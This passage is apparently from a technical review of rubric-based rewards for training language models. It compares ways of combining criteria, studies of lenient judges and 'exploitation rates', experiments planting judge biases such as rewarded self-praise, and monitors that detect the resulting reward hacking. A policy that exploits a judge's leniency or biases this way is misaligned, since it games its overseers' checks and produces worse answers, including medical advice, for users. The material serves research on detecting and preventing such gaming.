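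Averaging the aspects without standardising them lowered the late-training average on Arena-Hard to 64.76, below the plain sum's. Xia, Xu and Shi explain that aspects with widely varying scores then dominate. These are often the aspects with few criteria, as a simple example shows. Suppose one aspect has four equally weighted criteria and another has one, and each criterion is independently met half the time. In a plain sum, the larger aspect's score has twice the standard deviation of the smaller one's. If the criteria are first averaged within each aspect, the larger aspect's score has half the standard deviation of the smaller one's, so the imbalance is just as large but in the opposite direction.

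All these results come from one small model, and the scores have no error margins. Scores from different papers are not comparable. The untrained Qwen3-4B scores 61.75 on Arena-Hard v2.0 here but 14.7 in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, so only differences within a paper are informative. The uneven progress in *Focal Reward* suggests that larger models also need some correction, but that paper does not test this particular correction.

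### Adding what the rubric does not explain

Balancing the aspects cannot help with a quality that no criterion covers. To capture such qualities, Xia, Xu and Shi add an overall score from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences. They treat this score as one more aspect and put it last in the Cholesky order, so whitening removes the part that the rubric's aspects predict and leaves a residual. If a funny story gets a higher overall score than its coherence and pacing predict, it receives extra reward even though the rubric does not mention humour. The method averages the residual with the whitened rubric aspects and standardises the result within the group.

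Xia, Xu and Shi tested this only for chat, because ready-made preference models for science and medicine are hard to find. The late-training averages on Arena-Hard were:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain rubric sum | 67.41 |
| Standardised rubric aspects | 72.46 |
| Preference score alone | 77.08 |
| Rubric sum plus preference score | 78.12 |
| Standardised aspects plus preference score | 78.13 |
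| Whitened aspects plus preference residual | 79.58 |

The preference score alone did better than even the repaired rubric. Arena-Hard is based on overall preferences, so it favours a policy trained on them. Whitening added about 1.5 points to the best of the simpler combinations.

Whitening may have helped simply by giving the preference score more influence. Take one standardised rubric score v and one standardised preference score p, with a correlation of 0.6. Adding v to the residual of p gives

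v + (p − 0.6v) / 0.8 = 0.25v + 1.25p

The preference score now counts five times as much as the rubric score, although the method appears to weight them equally. If the correlation is above about 0.71, the coefficient of v becomes negative. Of two answers with the same preference score, the one that did worse on the rubric would then get the higher reward. The figures change when there are several rubric aspects, but if the preference score correlates positively with them, the shift towards it remains. Xia, Xu and Shi report no run that simply gives the preference score a larger weight, which would test this explanation. Their method also whitens the rubric aspects against each other, so part of the gain could come from that.

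Removing overlap also assumes that it is double counting. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining statistics into country rankings, warns against assuming this from correlation alone. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but they may still measure different things.

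### What equal weights assume

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and adds that equal weights are still weights. Standardising every aspect therefore replaces the rubric writer's judgement with the judgement that all aspects deserve equal weight. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for coherence, because its writer cares most about coherence, and one for a fitting title. If the title counts as a separate aspect, it gets the same weight as coherence. Multiplying the weights of all the coherence criteria by ten would not correct this, because the standardised coherence score would stay the same. The writer would have to weight the aspects instead.

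The result also depends on how one divides the criteria into aspects. In a chat rubric that covers all five aspects, communication style has a fifth of the weight. Splitting it into readability and conciseness would give the two together a third. It would also protect conciseness better, since the method doesn't prevent a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another in the same aspect. Xia, Xu and Shi acknowledge that they divided the criteria by hand and that others might divide them differently.

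### When small differences are mostly noise

Standardising enlarges small differences, including those caused by the judge's mistakes. Suppose an aspect has one criterion and all eight responses meet it, but the judge fails one. That response gets −2.65 on the aspect and the others get +0.38. If four of the eight had really failed, each of those four would have got only −1. A mistaken failure can therefore lower a response's score more than a real failure shared by half the group.

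*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that in ordinary GRPO the minimum noise in an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, but made little difference in mathematics with exact pass-or-fail rewards. Both findings concern the total reward. Standardising each aspect separately applies the same division to all of them, including those where the responses hardly differ.

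The last step of Xia, Xu and Shi's repair, which standardises the averaged scores again, can also magnify very small differences between stories. In the four-story group, the standardised scores cancel exactly, so every story averages zero. If the judge gives the last story 8.2 for character instead of 8, the averages move away from zero by at most 0.04. Standardising them again turns them into advantages between −1.47 and +1.06, so a change of 0.2 in one score determines what the policy learns from the group. GDPO mostly avoids this problem because it rescales across the whole batch.

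In a related experiment, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that giving criteria equal influence can make rankings worse, even without any guesswork about which criteria a response meets. They studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, based on how much more probability the judge assigns to "yes" than to "no". For each criterion, they measured the gap between the average score of responses that truly meet it and that of responses that don't. When weights are equal, a criterion with a wider gap has more influence on the total. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gaps averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

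Fan and colleagues then used the correct labels to rescale every criterion to the same gap. The share of groups that the judge's total ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a narrow gap also enlarges the errors in that criterion's scores. This isn't a direct test of Xia, Xu and Shi's method, which divides by the standard deviation within a group, but small divisors enlarge errors in both methods.

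Fan and colleagues limit how much any single criterion can contribute. For each group, they split the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and clip any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. They tested this by training Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each. The model's WritingBench score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw scores and 52.2 with clipped scores, averaged over three runs. Clipping avoids dividing by a small number, but it limits each criterion separately, so an aspect with many criteria can still outweigh one with few.

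## What the rubric leaves out and what the judge lets through

Giving every aspect the same spread changes how much each score counts, but it does not correct a judge that passes a story on a criterion the story fails, or a rubric that omits a fault that would bother any reader. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured these two problems separately. They had stronger judges grade the same responses against the same rubrics to find the first judge's errors, then compare responses without seeing the rubrics to find what the rubrics left out.

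### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. The reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, judged the other. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results, but its grades were not used as rewards.

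Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority vote:

| Judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Passes wrongly | Fails wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

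Both judges were more often too lenient than too strict.

### The exploitation rate

During training, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions every 25 steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge passes it now but did not pass it at the previous check. The credit counts as wrong if all three panel models reject it. The exploitation rate is then

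weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a judge starts to pass a policy's stories on four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects two of those passes, one with weight 3 and one with weight 1. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also rose by about 25 points when GPT-4o-mini graded their medical answers.

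The rate is a share, so it can rise because wrong credits become more common or because correct ones become rarer. Some of the increase probably came from real improvement coming to an end. In medicine, the reward the panel would have given rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising.

HealthBench is a separate check because its grader, GPT-4.1, was neither a training judge nor a panel member. The untrained model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and scored 31.6% at step 450.

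Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that the judge that agrees best with frontier models does not always produce the best policy. Their 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 on HealthBench when trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, which agreed less well with the frontier models. With Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, it scored 0.45. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the difference between the judges.

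But those runs lasted only about 100 steps, and Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the two policies were about 1 point apart on HealthBench at step 100 and almost 4 points apart at step 450. So a weak judge can look nearly as good as a strong one in a short run.

### Whether the panel is right

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a credit counts as correct if even one panel model approves it. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are reliable.

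To check, they compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally and reaches 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so by this test it was about as accurate as the panel. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been disagreements between equally good judges. GPT-4o-mini was worse, at 76.3 and 74.5.

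*RubricEval* (2026) also supports the rule of unanimity. When four judges agreed on whether a response met an instruction-following criterion, they were right 96.6% of the time. Disputed criteria are much harder to judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy judges, reports that 18 judges had accuracies from 56% to 85% on the harder half of these cases, where guessing would give 50%.

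Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a policy can learn to write responses that mislead even the stronger judge used as the reference.

### How a judge passes what it should fail

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each one, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. Here they are with invented examples from grading the lighthouse story:

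| Error | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial fulfilment | 36.0% | The story explains why the keeper took the job and why the keeper is leaving it | Only the reason for leaving |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | The keeper admits to having let a ship run aground | The keeper avoids looking at the rocks |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The last scene returns to the stopped clock from the first | The last scene mentions that time is running out |

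In most cases of partial fulfilment, the criterion had several required parts and the judge accepted an answer that left one out, even though the judges were instructed to pass such a criterion only if every part was met. Splitting the criterion in two could make the omission easier to notice, but the two new criteria would have to share its weight.

Implied content is harder to score in fiction than in medical writing. A patient needs a warning stated outright, but a good reader of a story may well take a character's averted eyes as an admission. If the rubric does not specify whether implication is enough, a lenient judge will credit admissions that are not there, and training with a strict judge will teach the policy to spell everything out.

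GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of error made up similar shares of the total for both judges and in both domains. The method may have exaggerated this similarity. GPT-5.4's instructions were written on the assumption that the judge had been fooled, and required a structural reason that did not mention the topic, so GPT-5.4 had no way to report that the panel was wrong.

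### Biases planted in a judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed a policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to grade a response against the rubric and another to check it for a particular habit:

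reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response shows the habit and 0 if it does not. They tested four habits: using certain words, ending with warm phrases, praising one's own answer, and following a fixed three-part layout. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and it trained either on HealthBench or on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks.

The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight combinations. Wang and colleagues date the start of the hacking to the step where two measures have both passed set thresholds: the average gap between the reward and the rubric score, and how common the habit is among the highest-scoring responses.

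| Habit | Task | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm endings | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the habit in good responses, those with rubric scores above 0.5, with its odds in poor ones during the first 60 steps. If a habit appears in 20% of good responses (odds of 0.25) and a third of poor ones (odds of 0.5), the ratio is 0.5. The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, which was much more common in poor responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a habit often accompanies good work, rewarding the good work reinforces the habit too.

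This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only six cases. If it holds for fiction, and the policy's better stories already tend to end by stating their theme, a judge that rewards such endings would do damage early in training.

The policy never exploited warm endings on VerInstruct or the three-part layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think both were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover the bonus. On HealthBench, the policy began to exploit the favoured words sooner when the bonus was larger, at step 70 with a bonus of 1 compared with step 133 with a bonus of 0.3.

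The hacking made the policy worse at its task. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised its score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But a different judge's scores may not reflect such damage. After training on VerInstruct, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

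A bonus of 0.5 is large next to a rubric score between 0 and 1, so a real bias might take longer to show. Only the bonus differs between CHERRL's runs, which makes it much clearer what caused the change.

### Warning signs during training

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. They add the rubric to the policy's prompt and have the policy write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable those same responses are for the policy with and without the rubric in the prompt:

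gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric as with it. If the per-token averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes each token about 26% less probable on average.

Responses written with the rubric in view are a useful standard because they meet the rubric much better. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the model's score without sight of the rubric above 0.38.

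In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose almost to the end, so they did not indicate this peak.

Wang and colleagues built a different kind of monitor, a language-model agent that reads the policy's responses and their scores from various points in training. It looks for a habit that has become more common, then narrows down when the habit took hold. The agent detected the hacking in all six CHERRL runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read a fixed sample of the policy's reasoning and answers, each missed it in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test does not show how often the agent raises false alarms.

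The self-internalization gap measures how close the policy has come to following the rubric, so it can miss problems that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap improved until the last checkpoint, even though the answers had by then become worse in ways the rubric hardly covered.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from that run with the untrained model on 500 medical questions. When the panel models judged the answers by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

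| Quality | Untrained model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

All three panel models reported a gain in completeness and losses in factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions that favoured short answers. Their prompt named the five qualities in the table and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The comparison is therefore closer to one between two standards than to a test against what readers prefer without instructions.

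The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, giving 5 for one or two minor errors and 3 for three or four. An answer with 5% of its claims wrong would therefore score 5 if it made 20 claims (one error) but 3 if it made 60 (three errors).

Something like this seems to have happened in training. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked individual claims in answers to 200 of the questions and found that answers which included more of the content the rubric asked for tended to contain more false claims. But the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how much of that content an answer included. The lower score is still reasonable for medical advice, since one false claim can hurt a patient even if the rest are true.

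A stronger judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality as scored by GPT-5.4 alone fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

The loss was also smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B fell by only 0.24 overall. Answer length is a more likely reason than HealthBench's rubrics. The trained policy's answers were about 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's on HealthBench, and almost three times as long on the original questions. Mahmoud and colleagues note that physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics and gave more weight to penalties for faults, but the rubrics cannot explain the smaller loss because the policy never trained on them and the judges who rated overall quality did not see them.

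### Rewards for adding and penalties for faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged the longer answers. A presence criterion rewards a response for containing something, such as a mention of the keeper's daughter. An absence criterion penalises a fault, such as a scene that repeats what the reader already knows. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 medical criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Listing every way an answer can be bloated, misleading or wrong is much harder than listing what a good answer should include.

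During training with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The panel's safety rating nonetheless fell slightly.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.525), while absence criteria showed no such link. But presence scores and length both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

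Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested the explanation by changing the reward. They used the same medical questions and starting model with a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and GPT-5.4 graded the results:

| Reward | Rubric score | Sentences both needed and correct | Preferred to untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
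| Usual weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Giving more weight to the absence criteria barely helped, so the balance of weights cannot be the whole problem. This still fits the idea that faults are hard to list, because a heavier weight has no effect on a fault that no criterion covers. Adding two general criteria, one against unnecessary material and one against false claims, also helped little. Each gives a single verdict on the whole answer, so once an answer has failed, more padding brings no further penalty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the sum itself, in which extra material can offset any penalty.

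The reward that did work grades every sentence. The judge checks whether each sentence is factually correct and whether it contributes enough towards meeting some criterion. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that pass both checks. With R as the usual rubric score, the reward is

2PR / (P + R)

An answer with a rubric score of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 gets 0.32, and cutting its padding would raise the reward. Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring precision rather than this formula. When Ryu and colleagues used the plain average of the two scores, precision was slightly higher, at 55.3%, but the rubric score dropped to 26.2%.

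The 68.0% figure comes from the same judging prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which rewards conciseness and accuracy and so favours a policy trained for precision. With a different judging prompt, the judge preferred the trained policy even more often, on 84.8% of the questions.

Ryu and colleagues count a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion, which is a problem for fiction. If a story's rubric does not mention humour or atmosphere, every joke and every description of the sea would lower the story's precision, and the policy would lose reward for including them.

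## Requiring criteria to hold together instead of adding them

A developer can also keep the criteria as they are and change the rule that combines them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several such rules on medical questions. Its own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

### Two measures of a medical answer

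The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions from RubricHub, with Doubao-mini as the judge. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the results on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind of score papers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on a second set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers didn't use in training. These criteria measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the person asking, for example whether it recommends emergency care clearly or buries that advice in other text.

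The results for the trained models are averages over three runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole checklist scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
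| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One of them is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The model trained with ProRubric replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

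DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts on HealthBench answers nearly as well as the average physician (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores but also ranked the untrained model first, at 33.7, and the sum last among these rewards, at 14.4. It scored the grouped criteria at 22.4, the whole checklist at 21.6 and ProRubric at 20.3, so the order of the three better rewards depends on the judge. With a third judge, from the same family as the training judge, the score fell much less under the sum, from 78.0 to 69.8. A developer who evaluates a model with a judge from the same family as the training judge may therefore underestimate the damage.

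### How the groups work

Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for each question into two to five groups. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, a fault such as delaying urgent care that makes the answer fail the whole group, whatever else it contains. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

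Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it does not. An answer complies with a criterion that describes a fault by avoiding the fault. With Wₖ as the weight of group k and W as the total weight, the reward is

r = Σₖ (Wₖ / W) × (product of qᵢ over the criteria in group k)

One failed criterion makes its group's product zero. Now let pᵢ be the probability that the policy complies with criterion i, and suppose the criteria are independent. Raising pᵢ then raises the expected reward at the rate

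(Wₖ / W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in group k)

Under the usual sum, this rate is always the criterion's own share of the weight. Suppose there are six equally weighted criteria in two groups of three, and the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. The sum rises by 0.017 on average. With the groups, the reward rises by 0.041 if the policy meets each of the other two criteria in the group 90% of the time, but by only 0.002 if it meets each of them 20% of the time. An easy criterion therefore adds little while its group contains a hard one that the policy usually fails. Once the policy reliably meets the easy criteria, meeting the hard one adds nearly the whole group's weight.

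The groups themselves still add up, so a high score on one can make up for failure on another. One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that treats the accident as non-urgent fails the first group. If it passes the other three, it still gets 174/233, or 0.75.

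The multiplication describes how the reward is meant to work. In training, the judge reads each group's description and returns one verdict, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. A lenient judge can still pass a group that has a part missing, the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found. ProRubric therefore changes both how the judge reads the criteria and how the results combine.

### Testing a reward before training

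The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Whole checklist | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
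| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

When the criterion scores were added up, an answer could lose its key advice, gain a medical term and still score about 6 points higher. The needless test didn't lower the score because no criterion forbade it. ProRubric's failure clauses did lower the score for it, but so did scoring the whole checklist at once, without such clauses. A judge that gives one overall score can apparently mark an answer down for a fault the rubric doesn't mention.

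Dropping the key advice lowered the score only slightly under all of these rewards. With ProRubric, it lowered the score by 2.2 points, the same amount that naming one item raised it. The untrained answers may already have failed the groups that contained the advice, in which case removing it could not lower their score on those groups.

Comparing rewards on unedited answers reveals less. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and tried four ways of weighting and combining them, none of which required criteria to be met together. Depending on the rule, the better of two answers got the higher total 72.2% to 73.2% of the time with one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% with another. Rules that rank existing answers almost equally well can still have different effects in training, because the policy can learn to write the unusual answers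 that the rules score differently.

### How much of the loss grouping recovers

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the sum. The researchers tested whether simpler changes could do the same. Halving the limit on response length made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still be part of the problem. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicate ones did not help either.

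A penalty for moving away from the untrained model made a larger difference when combined with ProRubric. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, and answers averaged 4,900 characters. The sum with the same penalty scored 27.9 and 27.7. ProRubric with the penalty loses some of the gain in coverage but keeps most of the original appropriateness, which may be the better trade-off for medical advice.

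DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the untrained model 54.1 for appropriateness, and no rubric reward in these experiments, including ProRubric, brought the score back to that level. In a second set of runs with regular checkpoints, training on the sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. ProRubric's grouping made the fall slower and smaller, with scores of 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at step 300. The pattern was the same for the larger Qwen3-8B, whose score fell from 62.5 to 29.5 with the sum and to 45.8 with ProRubric.

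Training Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. It also matched ProRubric on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, scoring 35.1 against 34.7. Each example was the highest-scoring of six samples on a rubric, so selecting answers by a rubric did not cause the damage that optimising the sum did. Performance fell elsewhere, including by 5.7 points on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions.

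The researchers attribute the loss mainly to the aggregation, while Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed it to faults the rubric did not cover. Another experiment supports both explanations. The researchers added one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum, almost as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without reducing coverage. Some gain was to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. It also carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, far more than a typical criterion.

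### Whether every criterion has to hold

A version with four levels of credit for each group scored 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, about the same as ProRubric, so all-or-nothing credit does not explain ProRubric's advantage. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

They also merged all the groups of criteria into one. Appropriateness was 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. With only one pass-or-fail verdict per answer, all eight answers tied in about two thirds of the GRPO groups. Stricter rules make it harder for one criterion to compensate for another, but they can also produce more ties, which give the policy nothing to learn from.

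In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a paper on following detailed instructions, all-or-nothing credit did better than partial credit. A policy rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for one rewarded for the share of criteria it met and 55.7 for one trained on an equal mixture of the two rewards. The strict reward matched the benchmark, which counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion. Readers seldom judge stories that way, since one weak scene doesn't make the rest worthless.

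### One score for the whole checklist

In the method that came closest to ProRubric, the judge reads the original checklist and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10, without groups, new descriptions or failure clauses. This method reached 36.7 on appropriateness, against ProRubric's 36.8, and varied very little between runs. With Qwen3-8B it did slightly better than ProRubric, at 47.6 against 45.8. If one score works this well, there is less reason to train on separate verdicts than there seems to be.

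Gunjal and colleagues had already found that a judge's overall grade worked better than a weighted sum. They give the judge the criteria with labels such as "essential" and "optional" and instruct it to consider them all together. The labels seem to matter little, since policies trained on rubrics with labels scored 37.2% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 38.8% for those trained without them.

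Written criteria can guide a judge even when nobody adds up separate verdicts on them. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, a policy trained on the judge's overall grade scored 26.7% when the judge had the rubric and 22.0% when it did not.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the opposing case, which is that separate verdicts average out the judge's mistakes. If M equally weighted criteria have independent errors of the same size, the variance of the error in their average is 1/M of the variance for one criterion. With ten criteria, that is a tenth. Errors with a common cause do not cancel in this way. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the fraction becomes

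1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ

If judges' errors correlated at 0.26, like the leftover essay scores in Sunkavalli's study, averaging ten criteria would reduce the error variance only to about a third of a single criterion's. Averaging also can't correct a judge that consistently passes something it should fail, which is the kind of error a policy learns to exploit.

To see which qualities change during training, a developer could train on the overall score and have another judge grade the qualities separately.

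### Prerequisites among criteria

A less drastic change is to reduce the credit for a criterion only when something it depends on is missing. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GEAR. For each rubric, a graph records which criteria depend on which others. The dependence can be weak or strong, or one criterion may apply only if another holds.

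Suppose the judge gives a criterion a score of p, and the criterion it depends on has a score of q, both between 0 and 1. The adjusted score is

p × [q + (1 − q)λ]

where λ is 0.6 for a weak dependence, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that applies only if the other holds. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each. In the lighthouse story, one criterion might ask the last scene to resolve the keeper's guilt, which requires the story to have established that guilt. If the judge gives the resolution 0.9 but the guilt only 0.2, a strong dependence lowers the credit for the resolution to 0.32, and a weak one lowers it to 0.61. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

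Lv and colleagues compared this with the plain sum and with hard gating, in which a failed prerequisite removes all credit for the criteria that depend on it. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the scores were:

| Test | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| PLawBench (law) | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |

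Hard gating did worse than the sum on all three tests, and again with a Llama model. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards deserved credit when the judge makes mistakes. This effect grows quickly with the number of criteria. If a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time, independently, an answer that meets five criteria passes all five checks only 59% of the time. ProRubric may lose less credit this way because its judge gives one verdict for the whole group.

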